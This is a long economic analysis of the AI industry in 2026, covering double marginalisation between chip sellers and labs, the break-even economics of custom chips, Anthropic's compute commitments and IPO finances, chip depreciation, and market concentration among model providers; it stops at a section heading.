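Suppose demand for tokens again follows P = 10 − Q, and the chips needed to produce a million tokens cost $2 to make. One company sells these chips to one lab, and neither has any rivals. The lab's most profitable price is halfway between what it pays for the chips and $10, the price at which nobody buys. If the chip seller charges $6 for chips that cost it $2, the lab charges $8 per million tokens and sells 2 trillion tokens a day. The chip seller then makes $8 million a day, compared with $7.5 million if it charged $5 or $7.

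| | Price per million tokens | Tokens sold a day | Chip seller's profit | Lab's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies | $8 | 2 trillion | $8 million | $4 million | $12 million |
| One company | $6 | 4 trillion | | | $16 million |

If the lab cut its price from $8 to $7, it would sell 3 trillion tokens, but its profit would fall from $4 million to $3 million. The chip seller's profit would rise from $8 million to $12 million. The lab would get none of that gain, so it keeps the price at $8. A company that owned both businesses would charge $6 because that maximizes their combined profit.

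The two companies could get the same result with a better contract. The chip seller could charge $2, its own cost, plus a fixed fee of $10 million a day. The lab would then charge $6 for tokens and keep $6 million a day, and both companies would be better off.

Real labs have rivals, which changes the reason for designing chips. If several equally good labs undercut each other, as in Bertrand's argument, the price of tokens falls to what the labs pay for chips. The chip seller can then charge $6 and take the entire $16 million a day, while the labs make no profit. A lab that could make its own chips for $2 could charge just under $6 for tokens, take the whole market and earn almost $16 million a day.

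That advantage would shrink if the chip seller cut its price to the other labs, or if those labs designed their own chips. Once every lab's cost is $2, competition pushes the price of tokens towards $2, so customers get the savings while each lab still has to pay for its chip programme. Custom chips are therefore a poor way to escape low API margins if every large lab has them, although a lab without them could do even worse.

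### How many chips pay for a design

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab spends $1 billion designing a chip and saves $15,000 on each one it uses in place of a $30,000 Nvidia chip. It recovers the design cost after about 67,000 chips. The real cost may be lower. *Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (Cherney and Seetharaman, 2026) cites industry sources who put it at roughly half a billion dollars, which would halve the number of chips needed.

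The largest labs need far more chips than that. OpenAI wants its own chips to use 10 gigawatts of power by 2029. Nishball and colleagues put the capital cost of Nvidia's newest systems at about $38 per watt, so 10 gigawatts of them would cost about $380 billion. Saving 1% of that would cover the $1 billion almost four times.

The calculation assumes that the custom chip is as good as Nvidia's. The price of an H100 is only about half the cost of owning one, which is around $61,000 over five years. A $15,000 custom chip with the same other costs would bring the total to about $46,000, a saving of only a quarter. It therefore has to produce at least three quarters as many tokens as the H100 to break even. If it produces 60% as many, each token costs about 26% more than on an H100.

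For a small developer, even a good chip may not be worth designing. The invented company that sold 1,000 trillion tokens a year had a marginal cost of 50 cents per million. Cutting that by a quarter would save $125 million a year, so the company would need eight years to recover $1 billion, by which time the chip would be long out of date.

Software could easily wipe out the saving from a custom chip. A lab's new chip needs its own versions of the techniques that raised one Nvidia chip's output 14-fold. Nvidia has spent years on its software, and many engineers already know how to use it.

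Delays also reduce the savings from a custom chip, because competing chips keep improving. Patel describes Nvidia as tripling or quadrupling performance every two years while raising the price by 50% to 100%, which roughly halves the cost of a given amount of computing. At that rate, a custom chip expected to be 25% cheaper to run would lose its whole advantage if it arrived a year late.

The best measurements of Nvidia's progress come from SemiAnalysis' tests with DeepSeek R1. Nishball and colleagues report that the best GB300 setup produced about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the best H100 setup and cost about 70% more to own, so each token cost about a tenth as much. A chip that halved the H100's cost per token would have looked excellent when its designers started, but by the time it went on sale, its tokens would have cost about five times as much as the GB300's.

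Labs usually hire a partner to turn their design into a chip that a factory can make, and the partner charges a margin too. If that margin added $5,000 to the cost of each chip, the saving would fall to $10,000 per chip and the programme would need 100,000 chips to break even. The best-known partner is Broadcom. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, says that leading AI companies should not rely on another company's chips, though Broadcom earns money when they follow that advice.

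A developer that designs a chip also needs a factory to make it. In May, Nishball and colleagues expected demand for TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines to exceed capacity in the second half of 2026, and memory factories were already running at more than 90% of capacity. Patel thinks Nvidia booked its share of TSMC's capacity early, leaving Google short. A lab that is new to chips has to queue for the same capacity without Nvidia's record as a reliable customer.

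A developer may also replace its main model several times while a chip is in development. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) explains that a standard chip may have slightly more or less memory than a model needs, and that designing the two together removes the waste. But the more closely a chip fits the current model, the worse it may fit later models.

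### The chip programmes in late 2026

Google and Amazon have the most experience designing their own chips. Both have succeeded with them over many years, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. Google trains and runs Gemini on its tensor processing units (TPUs), which Broadcom helps design, and also supplies them to Anthropic. Google can therefore earn money from a competitor's use of its chips, as well as save money on its own models.

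Amazon's equivalent is Trainium. According to Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025), Amazon launched the third generation in December 2025 and said the new system offered more than four times the computing power and four times the energy efficiency of the previous one. Those figures are Amazon's own and compare Trainium only with its predecessor, so they don't show whether it is cheaper than Nvidia's chips. Nishball and colleagues say that Trainium 3 and Google's seventh-generation TPU have improved about as much as Nvidia's Blackwell, which produced 30 times as many tokens as the H100 generation had a year earlier. That suggests Amazon and Google are keeping up with Nvidia on speed, but it is weaker evidence about cost because it leaves out what the chips cost to buy and run.

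OpenAI started working with Broadcom in 2024 and unveiled its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. OpenAI (2026) says the chip went from initial design to the factory in nine months, partly because its own models helped with the design. Celestica provides the circuit boards and racks. Jalapeño only handles inference, and OpenAI was still testing samples in June. It said the chip would perform "substantially better" per watt than the best existing chips, but gave no figures and promised a technical report.

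OpenAI planned to put the first Jalapeño chips into use by the end of 2026 and large numbers in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). It will keep using Nvidia's chips, especially for training, and has begun using chips from Cerebras for inference. Jalapeño has had little time to affect OpenAI's costs, so the company's 2026 losses are almost no evidence of whether the chip will work.

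An inference chip also leaves much of a lab's computing bill unchanged. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. If an inference chip cut the cost of serving customers by a quarter, Anthropic would save at most about $740 million in six months. Such a chip could also do some research work, because reinforcement learning requires a model to produce huge numbers of answers. At Anthropic's size, the saving would still repay a $1 billion design in under a year, once the chip had replaced all the others used to serve customers.

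Anthropic is much further behind. Cherney and Seetharaman reported in April that it was considering its own chip because of the shortage, but had no dedicated team. *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic had hired Clive Chan, a former OpenAI chip engineer, but hadn't decided what the chip would do and might still drop the project. In August, Anthropic confirmed that it was building a chip team (Reuters, *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude hire engineers*). It gave no timetable and said it would keep using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

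The reports about Samsung go further than anything Anthropic has confirmed. Less than two weeks after news of the talks, Zafar (2026), in *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer*, relayed a claim that Samsung had won the contract. In October, HardverFokusz.hu's *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (2026) described a first run of about 200,000 chips on Samsung's 2-nanometre process, with Broadcom handling the design work. That run would be about three times the break-even number in the invented example.

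The reported specifications are a reason for caution, because the chip would do less than 10% more arithmetic for the same electricity than Nvidia's H100, which launched in 2022. It would perform 4,000 trillion simple calculations a second on 1,300 watts, compared with about 2,000 trillion on 700 watts for the H100. It would have much more memory, at 192 or 288 gigabytes compared with the H100's 80, and memory often limits how fast a chip can serve a large model. Still, either the figures are wrong or Anthropic is counting on advantages not included in them.

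Samsung would make sense as a partner if Anthropic's main concern is the shortage. TSMC's production lines are full, so by designing another chip to be made there, Anthropic would mostly be competing for the same slots. Samsung is losing money on its chip factory business and wants customers, so it could supply chips that Anthropic couldn't otherwise get, even if they were no cheaper than Nvidia's.

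Anthropic is also testing how much its own models can help design chips, according to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*. If Claude makes chip design much cheaper, a developer will need to make fewer chips to break even. But other companies can buy access to similar models, so more of them could afford to design chips, and the advantage of having a custom chip would shrink.

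### Buying from several suppliers

Anthropic has so far relied on several suppliers. It has agreements for up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity and about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs between 2027 and 2031, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. It also rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX, and Forkast lists AMD chips and Microsoft's cloud among its other sources. The reported first run of 200,000 Anthropic chips would use about 260 megawatts, or about 3% of the capacity in the Trainium and TPU agreements.

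A second supplier can be valuable even if a lab buys little from it. In the double marginalisation example, the chip seller charged $6 and the lab made $4 million a day. Suppose another company offers equally good chips for $4. The first seller has to match that price to keep the lab as a customer. The lab charges $7 per million tokens, sells 3 trillion a day and makes $9 million. Its profit more than doubles, although it hasn't changed supplier. A lab's own chip could have the same effect, so a chip programme might be worth the money even if it never supplies most of the lab's computing.

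The threat works only if the seller needs the customer. During a shortage, Nvidia can sell the same chips to another buyer, and a lab that walks away loses its place in the queue. Nishball and colleagues also argue that buyers in the spring of 2026 cared much more about getting chips than about their price, and that other chips could not fully replace Nvidia's in the most demanding work. The labs' bargaining power should therefore grow as the shortage eases, when price competition between them is also likely to intensify.

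A lab that uses several kinds of chips has to adapt its software to each one, and it can't always move work to whichever machines are idle. Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors. Google could reduce Anthropic's margin by raising the price of TPUs, though Anthropic's long contracts and other suppliers limit this.

Anthropic may still come to rely mainly on custom chips, most of them designed by other companies. 22V Research (2026) expects Nvidia's share of Anthropic's chips to peak in 2027, and custom chips from Broadcom, presumably including Google's TPUs, to make up over 70% of the total by the end of the decade. This is an investment firm's rough estimate. Current contracts give it some support, but they can't show which chips Anthropic will want in 2030.

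### How Nvidia could respond

Nvidia can make custom chips less attractive by improving its own chips faster than it raises their prices. Nishball and colleagues calculate that its new Rubin systems more than double the performance per watt of Blackwell, while the capital cost per watt rises by only about 2%. They think Nvidia is undercharging and could raise its prices without losing sales. That may be true for 2026, but higher prices would give every large customer more reason to finish its own chip. Nvidia might reasonably accept a lower margin now to prevent that.

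Nvidia could also charge customers different prices depending on how easily they could leave. It sells its main chips at similar prices to everyone, and competition regulators would probably object if it stopped. But Nishball and colleagues found that small cloud companies could pay twice as much as the largest ones for the same network switch. When a small company pays 94% more for networking, its whole installation costs about 10% more. In the Rubin systems, memory comes in separate modules, so Nvidia can price it separately too. If Nvidia gives discounts to labs with their own chips and charges everyone else more, smaller developers will fall further behind.

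Nvidia can also invest in its customers. Kshirsagar notes that it owns about 7% of CoreWeave, a cloud company that buys its chips, and announced in September 2025 that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Suppose a lab buys $40 billion of chips and Nvidia buys $10 billion of the lab's shares. The lab needs only $30 billion from elsewhere, and Nvidia doesn't have to cut its prices for anyone. If the shares are worth $10 billion, the chips are no cheaper, but a lab that is short of cash may still prefer this to waiting two years for its own chip. OpenAI accepted Nvidia's offer and, a few weeks later, also announced its 10-gigawatt plan with Broadcom.

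## Why developers take on their own data centres

In March 2026 the owner of a rented H100 kept about 95 cents of the $2.35 hourly rent, almost twice what Nvidia had made on the chip. A developer that owns its machines can keep that share, but it has to raise the money to buy them and continue paying for them when they are idle.

### Four ways to get computing power

A developer can rent chips by the hour or on a contract of several years, put its own chips in a building that another company runs, or own the whole site. The table uses Patel's estimate that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour to own over five years. The other prices are invented. The last two columns show the cost of each hour of useful work.

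| Arrangement | Who pays up front | Who pays for idle chips | Who keeps the owner's margin | Cost if always busy | Cost if busy 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rental | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Multi-year contract | Cloud company | Developer | Cloud company | $2.20 | $5.50 |
| Own chips, rented building | Developer for the chips, landlord for the building | Developer | Mostly the developer | $1.55 | $3.88 |
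| Own site | Developer | Developer | Developer | $1.40 | $3.50 |

At these prices, owning the site is cheaper than hourly rental once the chips are busy 47% of the time, while the multi-year contract is cheaper only once they are busy more than 73% of the time.

Under the contract, the developer bears the risk of idle chips and still pays the owner's margin. But it needs little cash at the start, because a cloud company or landlord can borrow much of the cost of building against the signed contract. In a shortage, a long contract may also be the only way to get a large number of chips.

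OpenAI has relied heavily on such contracts. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, OpenAI buys computing from Oracle. By October 2025 OpenAI had also signed contracts worth $22.4 billion with CoreWeave, as Kshirsagar notes. SpaceX, by contrast, owns Colossus, the data centres that xAI built in Memphis, so it loses money on any chips there that it can't use or rent out.

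Long contracts for chips can also lower token prices. A developer that rents chips by the hour and spends 50 cents on them for every million tokens won't sell those tokens for 40 cents. If it has already promised to pay for the chips, extra tokens cost it almost nothing, so selling at 40 cents is better than leaving the chips idle. If several developers had spare chips on these terms, they could push the price below the full cost of serving a token and lose even more than Bertrand's argument implies.

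### What Anthropic has signed

By 10 November 2026 Anthropic had agreed to purchases and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing and supporting infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Earlier reports gave lower totals because Anthropic kept signing contracts and journalists counted different ones.

The lowest figure came from a confidential draft of the prospectus. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, listed the six suppliers it covered:

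- Google: at least $111.1 billion
- Amazon: $110 billion
- Microsoft: $31.4 billion
- xAI: up to $84.5 billion
- AMD: more than $20 billion
- Broadcom: about $161.2 billion of equipment leases

| Total | Reported by | Date of the filing | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Almazora | September draft | Computing and equipment from six suppliers |
| $630 billion | Tully | 26 October | Seven computing and equipment contracts |
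| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | 26 October | At least $475 billion of cloud computing, plus chip leases |
| $800 billion | Downing | 26 October | Contracts for TPUs and GPUs |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | 10 November | All purchase commitments and leases |

Nearly half of the increase from $518 billion to $630 billion came from larger deals with SpaceX, Microsoft and Google. Google's minimum rose again, from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, in the week between the October filing and its first amendment.

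The October totals differ mostly in scope. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports from the filing that, at the end of June, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of minimum purchases and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. It added about $245 billion in new agreements after that. These figures add up to $832 billion, but they overlap, so the true total was lower. Anthropic also expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU computing between 2028 and 2031, which it leaves out of its table of commitments. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, included that spending, which is one reason her total differs from the others.

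Anthropic can't cancel most of these contracts. In the September draft, it had to pay about 80% of the $518 billion whether or not it used the computing. The other 20% is about the size of the xAI and AMD deals together. By October, Tully put the non-cancellable share at 70% of $630 billion. The share probably fell because the SpaceX deals, most of which Anthropic can end with 90 days' notice, had grown to as much as $120.5 billion.

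### Leasing chips and buildings separately

Anthropic is now moving towards the third arrangement in the first table, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power, build the data centre and run it, while Anthropic chooses the chips and takes on their cost. The first such site opened in 2026. According to Global Data Center Hub, Fluidstack develops and operates sites for Anthropic.

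Tully describes developers' move into data centres as buying chips, which make up most of the roughly 80% of a data centre's cost that goes on equipment. But much of it is leasing. Forlini reports that Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion over five years, before interest, under the leases it began signing around the end of September. Anthropic will take on most of an owner's risk without paying the full cost upfront.

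Macquarie, an Australian financial company, and GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, will fund and own new data centres in the United States and rent them to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026).

Anthropic commits to buildings early and chooses most of the chips later. This makes sense when a building takes longer to complete than a chip order and can house several kinds of chip. But some of its agreements for power and data centres last 20 years. The price rises every year, and Anthropic has to cover uncapped fuel costs. At some sites, purpose-built gas generators will supply the electricity.

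A five-year chip lease covers only a quarter of the term of the longest power contracts. If Anthropic needs less computing in 2032, it can let the chip leases expire, but it may have to pay for the power until the mid-2040s or find another company to take over the contracts. The advantage is that power doesn't go out of date, so Anthropic could install three more generations of chips on the same site.

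### The next year's bill

EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion a year, which is less than it has committed to pay in those twelve months.

Its other costs, leaving out the donation scheme, came to about $5.7 billion in the third quarter. If they stay at that level, Anthropic needs about $94 billion of revenue over the year to break even. The result depends heavily on growth:

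| Change in revenue each quarter | Revenue over the year | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 10% | $52 billion | −$41 billion |
| No change | $68 billion | −$26 billion |
| Grows 10% | $87 billion | −$7 billion |
| Grows 15% | $97 billion | +$4 billion |
| Grows 20% | $109 billion | +$16 billion |

To break even, Anthropic has to increase its revenue by about 13% a quarter, compared with growth of 47% in the third quarter. The calculation treats every payment as a cost of that year and assumes that Anthropic rents no extra computing on short contracts. It spent $5.0 billion on such contracts in the third quarter, so the growth it needs is probably higher.

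Anthropic can survive a bad year. It raised $81.3 billion by selling shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Cirrone and Chu (2026), in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*, point out that this alone would cover the first year's commitments, but they think later years will be much harder. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, also concludes from Anthropic's case that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the first thing to slow the growth of computing.

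Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to come due before the end of 2030. The bills grow after the first year, to an average of about $117 billion a year. To keep computing costs at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would then need about $200 billion of revenue a year, three times its current rate. Its revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September, so tripling within a few years is possible. But growth is slowing, and falling token prices would make the target harder to reach.

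Kahn reports that in June, Anthropic's customers were committed to about $10.8 billion of future spending, less than a sixth of what Anthropic itself had committed to spend over the next year. Anthropic has been offering discounts to large customers that agree to minimum payments over several years, so that some of its revenue is as fixed as its costs.

Anthropic accepts this risk because it thinks having too few chips would also be costly. Amodei said in December 2025 that a shortage of capacity could send customers to competitors. He also said that Anthropic has to order computing capacity years before it knows its revenue, and that it plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. The prospectus doesn't show whether Anthropic still plans this way after nine months in which its commitments grew several times over.

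Extra machines would be profitable if customers were waiting to use them. By Downing's figures, Anthropic took in more than $5 for each dollar it spent on computing to serve customers in the first half of 2026. Vaughan's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* gives this return as the reason Anthropic is pressing its partners to finish $530 billion of leased data centres sooner. The same machines would bring in much less if several developers had spare capacity at once.

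### How long a chip earns money

Companies spread the cost of a machine over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation. A $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year over six years and $10,000 a year over three. A shorter life can eliminate the owner's profit. The table assumes the H100 earns $2.35 an hour throughout its life and has other costs of 72 cents an hour:

| Useful life | Cost of the chip per hour | Total cost per hour | Owner's margin per hour |
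|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $1.71 | $2.43 | −$0.08 |
| 3 years | $1.14 | $1.86 | $0.49 |
| 5 years | $0.68 | $1.40 | $0.95 |
| 6 years | $0.57 | $1.29 | $1.06 |

Kshirsagar argued in October 2025 that AI chips last one to three years, while companies depreciate them over five or six. He cited an unnamed Google engineer who said that heat and electrical stress limit heavily used chips to one or two years, three at most. He added that newer chips soon make older ones uneconomic. Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as the older H100.

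Kshirsagar's example is Microsoft, which was spending about $80 billion a year on AI infrastructure. If half of that buys hardware that lasts three years, one year's purchases should cost about $13 billion a year. Spreading the expense over six years reduces it to about $6.5 billion a year. Microsoft therefore looks more profitable than it is, and he thinks this allows it to subsidise OpenAI's prices while customers are choosing their suppliers.

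Kshirsagar acknowledges that the accounting benefit is temporary. If Microsoft bought $40 billion of hardware every year, the difference between the two methods' annual charges would grow to $20 billion in the third year, when three years of purchases overlap. It would then shrink to nothing by the sixth year, because the slower method would be charging for six years of purchases. The difference would last longer if spending kept growing.

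H100s still rented at high prices in October 2026, four years after the chip's launch, which is evidence against a useful life of one to three years. But there was a shortage at the time, so those prices don't show what an H100 would earn if newer chips were plentiful.

In SemiAnalysis' tests, tokens cost about a tenth as much to produce on the newer GB300 as on an H100. If competition pushed token prices down to the GB300's cost, an H100 would earn about 14 cents an hour on that work, while its electricity alone costs roughly 10 cents an hour. The chip would still work, but its owner would recover almost none of the purchase price.

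Chip leases pass this risk to the developer. If the chips in Anthropic's new leases stopped being worth using after three years, Anthropic would still owe about $50 billion for the remaining two years.

### What the whole industry has to earn

The consulting firm Bain estimated in September 2025 that AI companies' revenue in 2030 would be $800 billion short of what they need to pay for their capital spending. In a draft paper, *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), Kshirsagar and his colleague Felix Chen put the gap at more than $1.5 trillion a year, assuming that chips wear out or go out of date within one to three years. Nearly half of their figure depends on that assumption, and most of the difference from Bain's estimate disappears if the chips last five years.

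A revenue gap is better understood as a warning that current spending plans depend on an enormous increase in demand than as a forecast of losses, because companies that expected to fall so far short would stop building.

Narayanan and Kapur's figure of $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year is far higher, but it counts the cost of the equipment twice, because net margin is already calculated after depreciation.

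Suppose instead that equipment takes half of revenue, similar to the share that computing took of Anthropic's revenue in mid-2026, and that other costs take 45%, leaving 5% as profit. The projected investment of $4 trillion to $8 trillion, spread over five years, comes to $0.8 trillion to $1.6 trillion a year, so the industry would need annual revenue of $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion, a tenth of Narayanan and Kapur's figure.

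Buildings and power equipment also last longer than chips. Kshirsagar cites a McKinsey projection that 60% of the spending will go on computing hardware and the rest on power, cooling and construction. If that other 40% lasts 20 years, the revenue needed depends on the life of the chips:

| Useful life of the chips | Yearly cost of equipment and buildings | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $0.6 trillion to $1.1 trillion | $1.1 trillion to $2.2 trillion |
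| 3 years | $0.9 trillion to $1.8 trillion | $1.8 trillion to $3.5 trillion |

Even the lowest of these figures is more than nine times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at their autumn 2026 rates, though Google, Microsoft and others also earn money from AI.

Narayanan and Kapur are still right that a 5% margin would disappoint investors. On $1.6 trillion of revenue, it gives a profit of $80 billion a year, a 2% return on the $4 trillion invested. The industry could recover its costs at that margin, but few investors would have put up the money if they had expected so little.

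If the industry has built too much, other companies may still be able to use what it built. After the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, new owners bought fibre networks cheaply and used them for decades. Kshirsagar thinks AI chips would be of little use to a newcomer, because a two-year-old chip can't compete with the latest ones. He may be underestimating the buildings and power connections, which would still be valuable to a company that could afford new chips.

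### Renting from competitors

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay its competitors Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the computing. Together with SpaceX, they account for up to 44% of its commitments. Anthropic warns investors that the three cloud companies could put their own needs first, or learn about its plans from the computing it uses. In a shortage, for example, Google has to decide how many TPUs to keep for Gemini and how many to rent to Anthropic.

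The cloud companies have reasons to treat Anthropic well too. They own shares in it, earn commission on its sales and expect decades of payments if the partnership lasts. Anthropic's contract with Google runs until 2033, and Anthropic has to pay the difference if it spends less than it promised. A supplier that cut Anthropic off would lose that revenue and reduce the value of its investment.

SpaceX has less to lose. In the spring of 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic computing at Colossus 1 for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Anthropic can therefore leave if demand falls, but SpaceX can also take the machines back for its own Grok models, or ask for a higher price when chips are scarce. At the full rate, the deal costs $3.75 billion a quarter, more than a third of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter. Anthropic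 would find it very difficult to replace that much capacity in three months.

Anthropic reduces the danger by running its models on four kinds of chip. It spent years building software that moves work between them, so it can shift some requests if one supplier raises its price. Its own data centres should further reduce its dependence on cloud companies, but competitors help pay for those too. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

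## How many providers the market can support

Few companies can carry bills the size of Anthropic's, and the number that can depends on their margins as well as their costs. Take again the example in which tokens cost $2 per million to serve and demand follows P = 10 − Q. Suppose equally good developers each build the amount of capacity that earns them the most, given what the others have built. Each extra developer lowers the price and leaves the others a smaller share:

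| Developers | Price per million tokens | Margin | Gross profit for each, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | 67% | $16.0 million |
| 2 | $4.67 | 57% | $7.1 million |
| 3 | $4.00 | 50% | $4.0 million |
| 4 | $3.60 | 44% | $2.6 million |
| 5 | $3.33 | 40% | $1.8 million |

If training, research and other fixed costs come to $2 million a day for each developer, four developers can make a profit. With a fifth, all five would lose money. If the fixed costs double to $4 million a day, the market can support only three, but if the number of buyers also doubles, it can support four again. The number of developers the market can support therefore depends on whether it grows faster than the cost of staying at the frontier.

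Developers partly choose how much they spend on training. In 1991 the economist John Sutton argued that when companies can win customers by spending more on quality, a growing market doesn't necessarily gain more companies, because the existing ones increase their spending as it grows. OpenAI's plan to double its training budget between 2026 and 2027 fits this pattern.

The table assumes that limited capacity holds prices up. If developers have spare machines and undercut each other until the price is $2.10, together they earn about $0.8 million a day, which doesn't cover the fixed costs of even one. Most would have to leave, and the last one left could raise its price to $6. A newcomer would then have to train an equally good model, knowing that its arrival might start another price war.

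### What Vipra and Korinek predicted

Vipra and Korinek (2023) gave the first full statement of this argument in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a Brookings Institution working paper. They thought the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, where one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than several can. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $100 million or more to train, while each answer cost very little, so the average cost of an answer fell as sales grew.

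They expected one or a few companies to lead, with intense competition among those behind, for whom the necessary chips, skilled staff and methods are easier to get. They also thought the leaders would try to protect their position by expanding into chips, cloud computing and products.

Much of this has happened. The paper named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the leading developers in 2023, and all three were still at the frontier in 2026. Many other companies sell less capable open-weight models at low prices.

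The labs have also moved into products. Vipra and Korinek mention that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the company would not compete with its customers, but OpenAI now sells a coding agent and legal software. Vipra and Korinek also worried that labs might favour some customers. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave a few partners early access, including the payments company Stripe, in which Altman had invested.

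But no company has come close to a monopoly at the frontier, and OpenAI has lost its early lead in sales. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's October run rate was equivalent to roughly $12.5 billion a quarter. How Anthropic books cloud sales explains only part of the difference.

Vipra and Korinek may also have overestimated the advantage of size. OpenAI spent about two thirds of its revenue on serving customers in late 2025, including free users. When serving costs are that high, spreading training costs over more customers lowers the average cost by less than it would for ordinary software.

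### How integration raises the cost of entry

A company that competes with an integrated rival may have to invest in several layers to match the rival's costs. In the example, if a newcomer also needs its own chips and a sales force, which raise its fixed costs from $2 million to $4 million a day, the market has room for three developers instead of four.

A newcomer doesn't have to build every layer if other companies sell what it lacks. It can rent Nvidia chips from a cloud company and sell its model to application developers. DeepSeek became a significant API seller without a cloud business or an office suite.

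Integration makes it harder for labs to sell their models when it removes independent customers. Any lab could once hope to sell its models to Cursor, but SpaceX now owns Cursor, so rival labs have to persuade a competitor to buy from them.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of companies' market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Four companies with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 here.

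Du estimates that the concentration index for companies selling model access fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from 2.2 equal-sized companies to 4.8. OpenAI accounts for the whole fall, because its share dropped from 65% to 34% and its contribution to the index from 4,225 to 1,156. The combined contribution of all the other companies rose from about 330 to 930, because some of them had become large. DeepSeek, for example, went from nothing to 13% of the market in 18 months. The four largest companies still had 81% of the market, compared with 95% three years earlier.

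A score of 2,086 counts as highly concentrated under the threshold of 1,800 that the US competition agencies adopted in December 2023. Du uses the old threshold of 2,500 to describe the market as moderately concentrated, and thinks its progress makes antitrust action less urgent. But the score fell by only about 200 points in the last year, compared with more than 1,300 in the first. Du also had to estimate the market shares indirectly, without data on how many tokens each company sells.

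A count of API sellers also leaves out AI use in products such as ChatGPT and Gemini in Google Docs, whose users don't buy tokens through an API. If more AI use moves into products, the API market could look competitive while a few companies control most of the AI people use.

The index also treats Anthropic and Google as separate companies, although Google supplies Anthropic with chips, owns shares in it and resells its models. If Google has 20% of the market and Anthropic 14%, they add 596 points to the index separately but would add 1,156 as a single company, raising the total to about 2,650. The lower figure is probably a better guide to prices, because the two companies compete for customers, but the higher one better reflects who controls the computing capacity.

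### Who controls which layer

| Company | Chips | Data centres | Models | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs TPUs and supplies them to rivals | Owns a large cloud business | Gemini, at the frontier | Search, Android, Chrome, Workspace |
| Microsoft | Designs some, buys many from Nvidia | Owns the Azure cloud | Has its own, but relies heavily on OpenAI's | Windows, Microsoft 365, Copilot |
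| Amazon | Designs Trainium | Owns the AWS cloud | Has its own, and resells Claude | Online shop, Alexa |
| SpaceX | Buys mostly from Nvidia | Owns Colossus and rents some of it to rivals | Grok, somewhat behind the leaders | X, Grok, Cursor |
| OpenAI | First inference chip due in use by the end of 2026 | Mostly rents | GPT-6, at the frontier | ChatGPT, Codex |
| Anthropic | Building a design team | Mostly rents, and leases chips for partners' sites | Claude, at the frontier | Claude Code, Claude Cowork |

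Only Google is strong at every layer. Microsoft and Amazon have computing capacity and customers but lack the leading models that OpenAI and Anthropic have, and those two labs need computing capacity. This is why the cloud companies invest in the labs, and why each side is trying to depend less on the other.

SpaceX has a presence at almost every layer of the AI industry, but its model, Grok, isn't among the best. Owning Cursor gives it customers for Grok, though the purchase also led OpenAI to stop supplying its models to Cursor.

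### A few integrated companies

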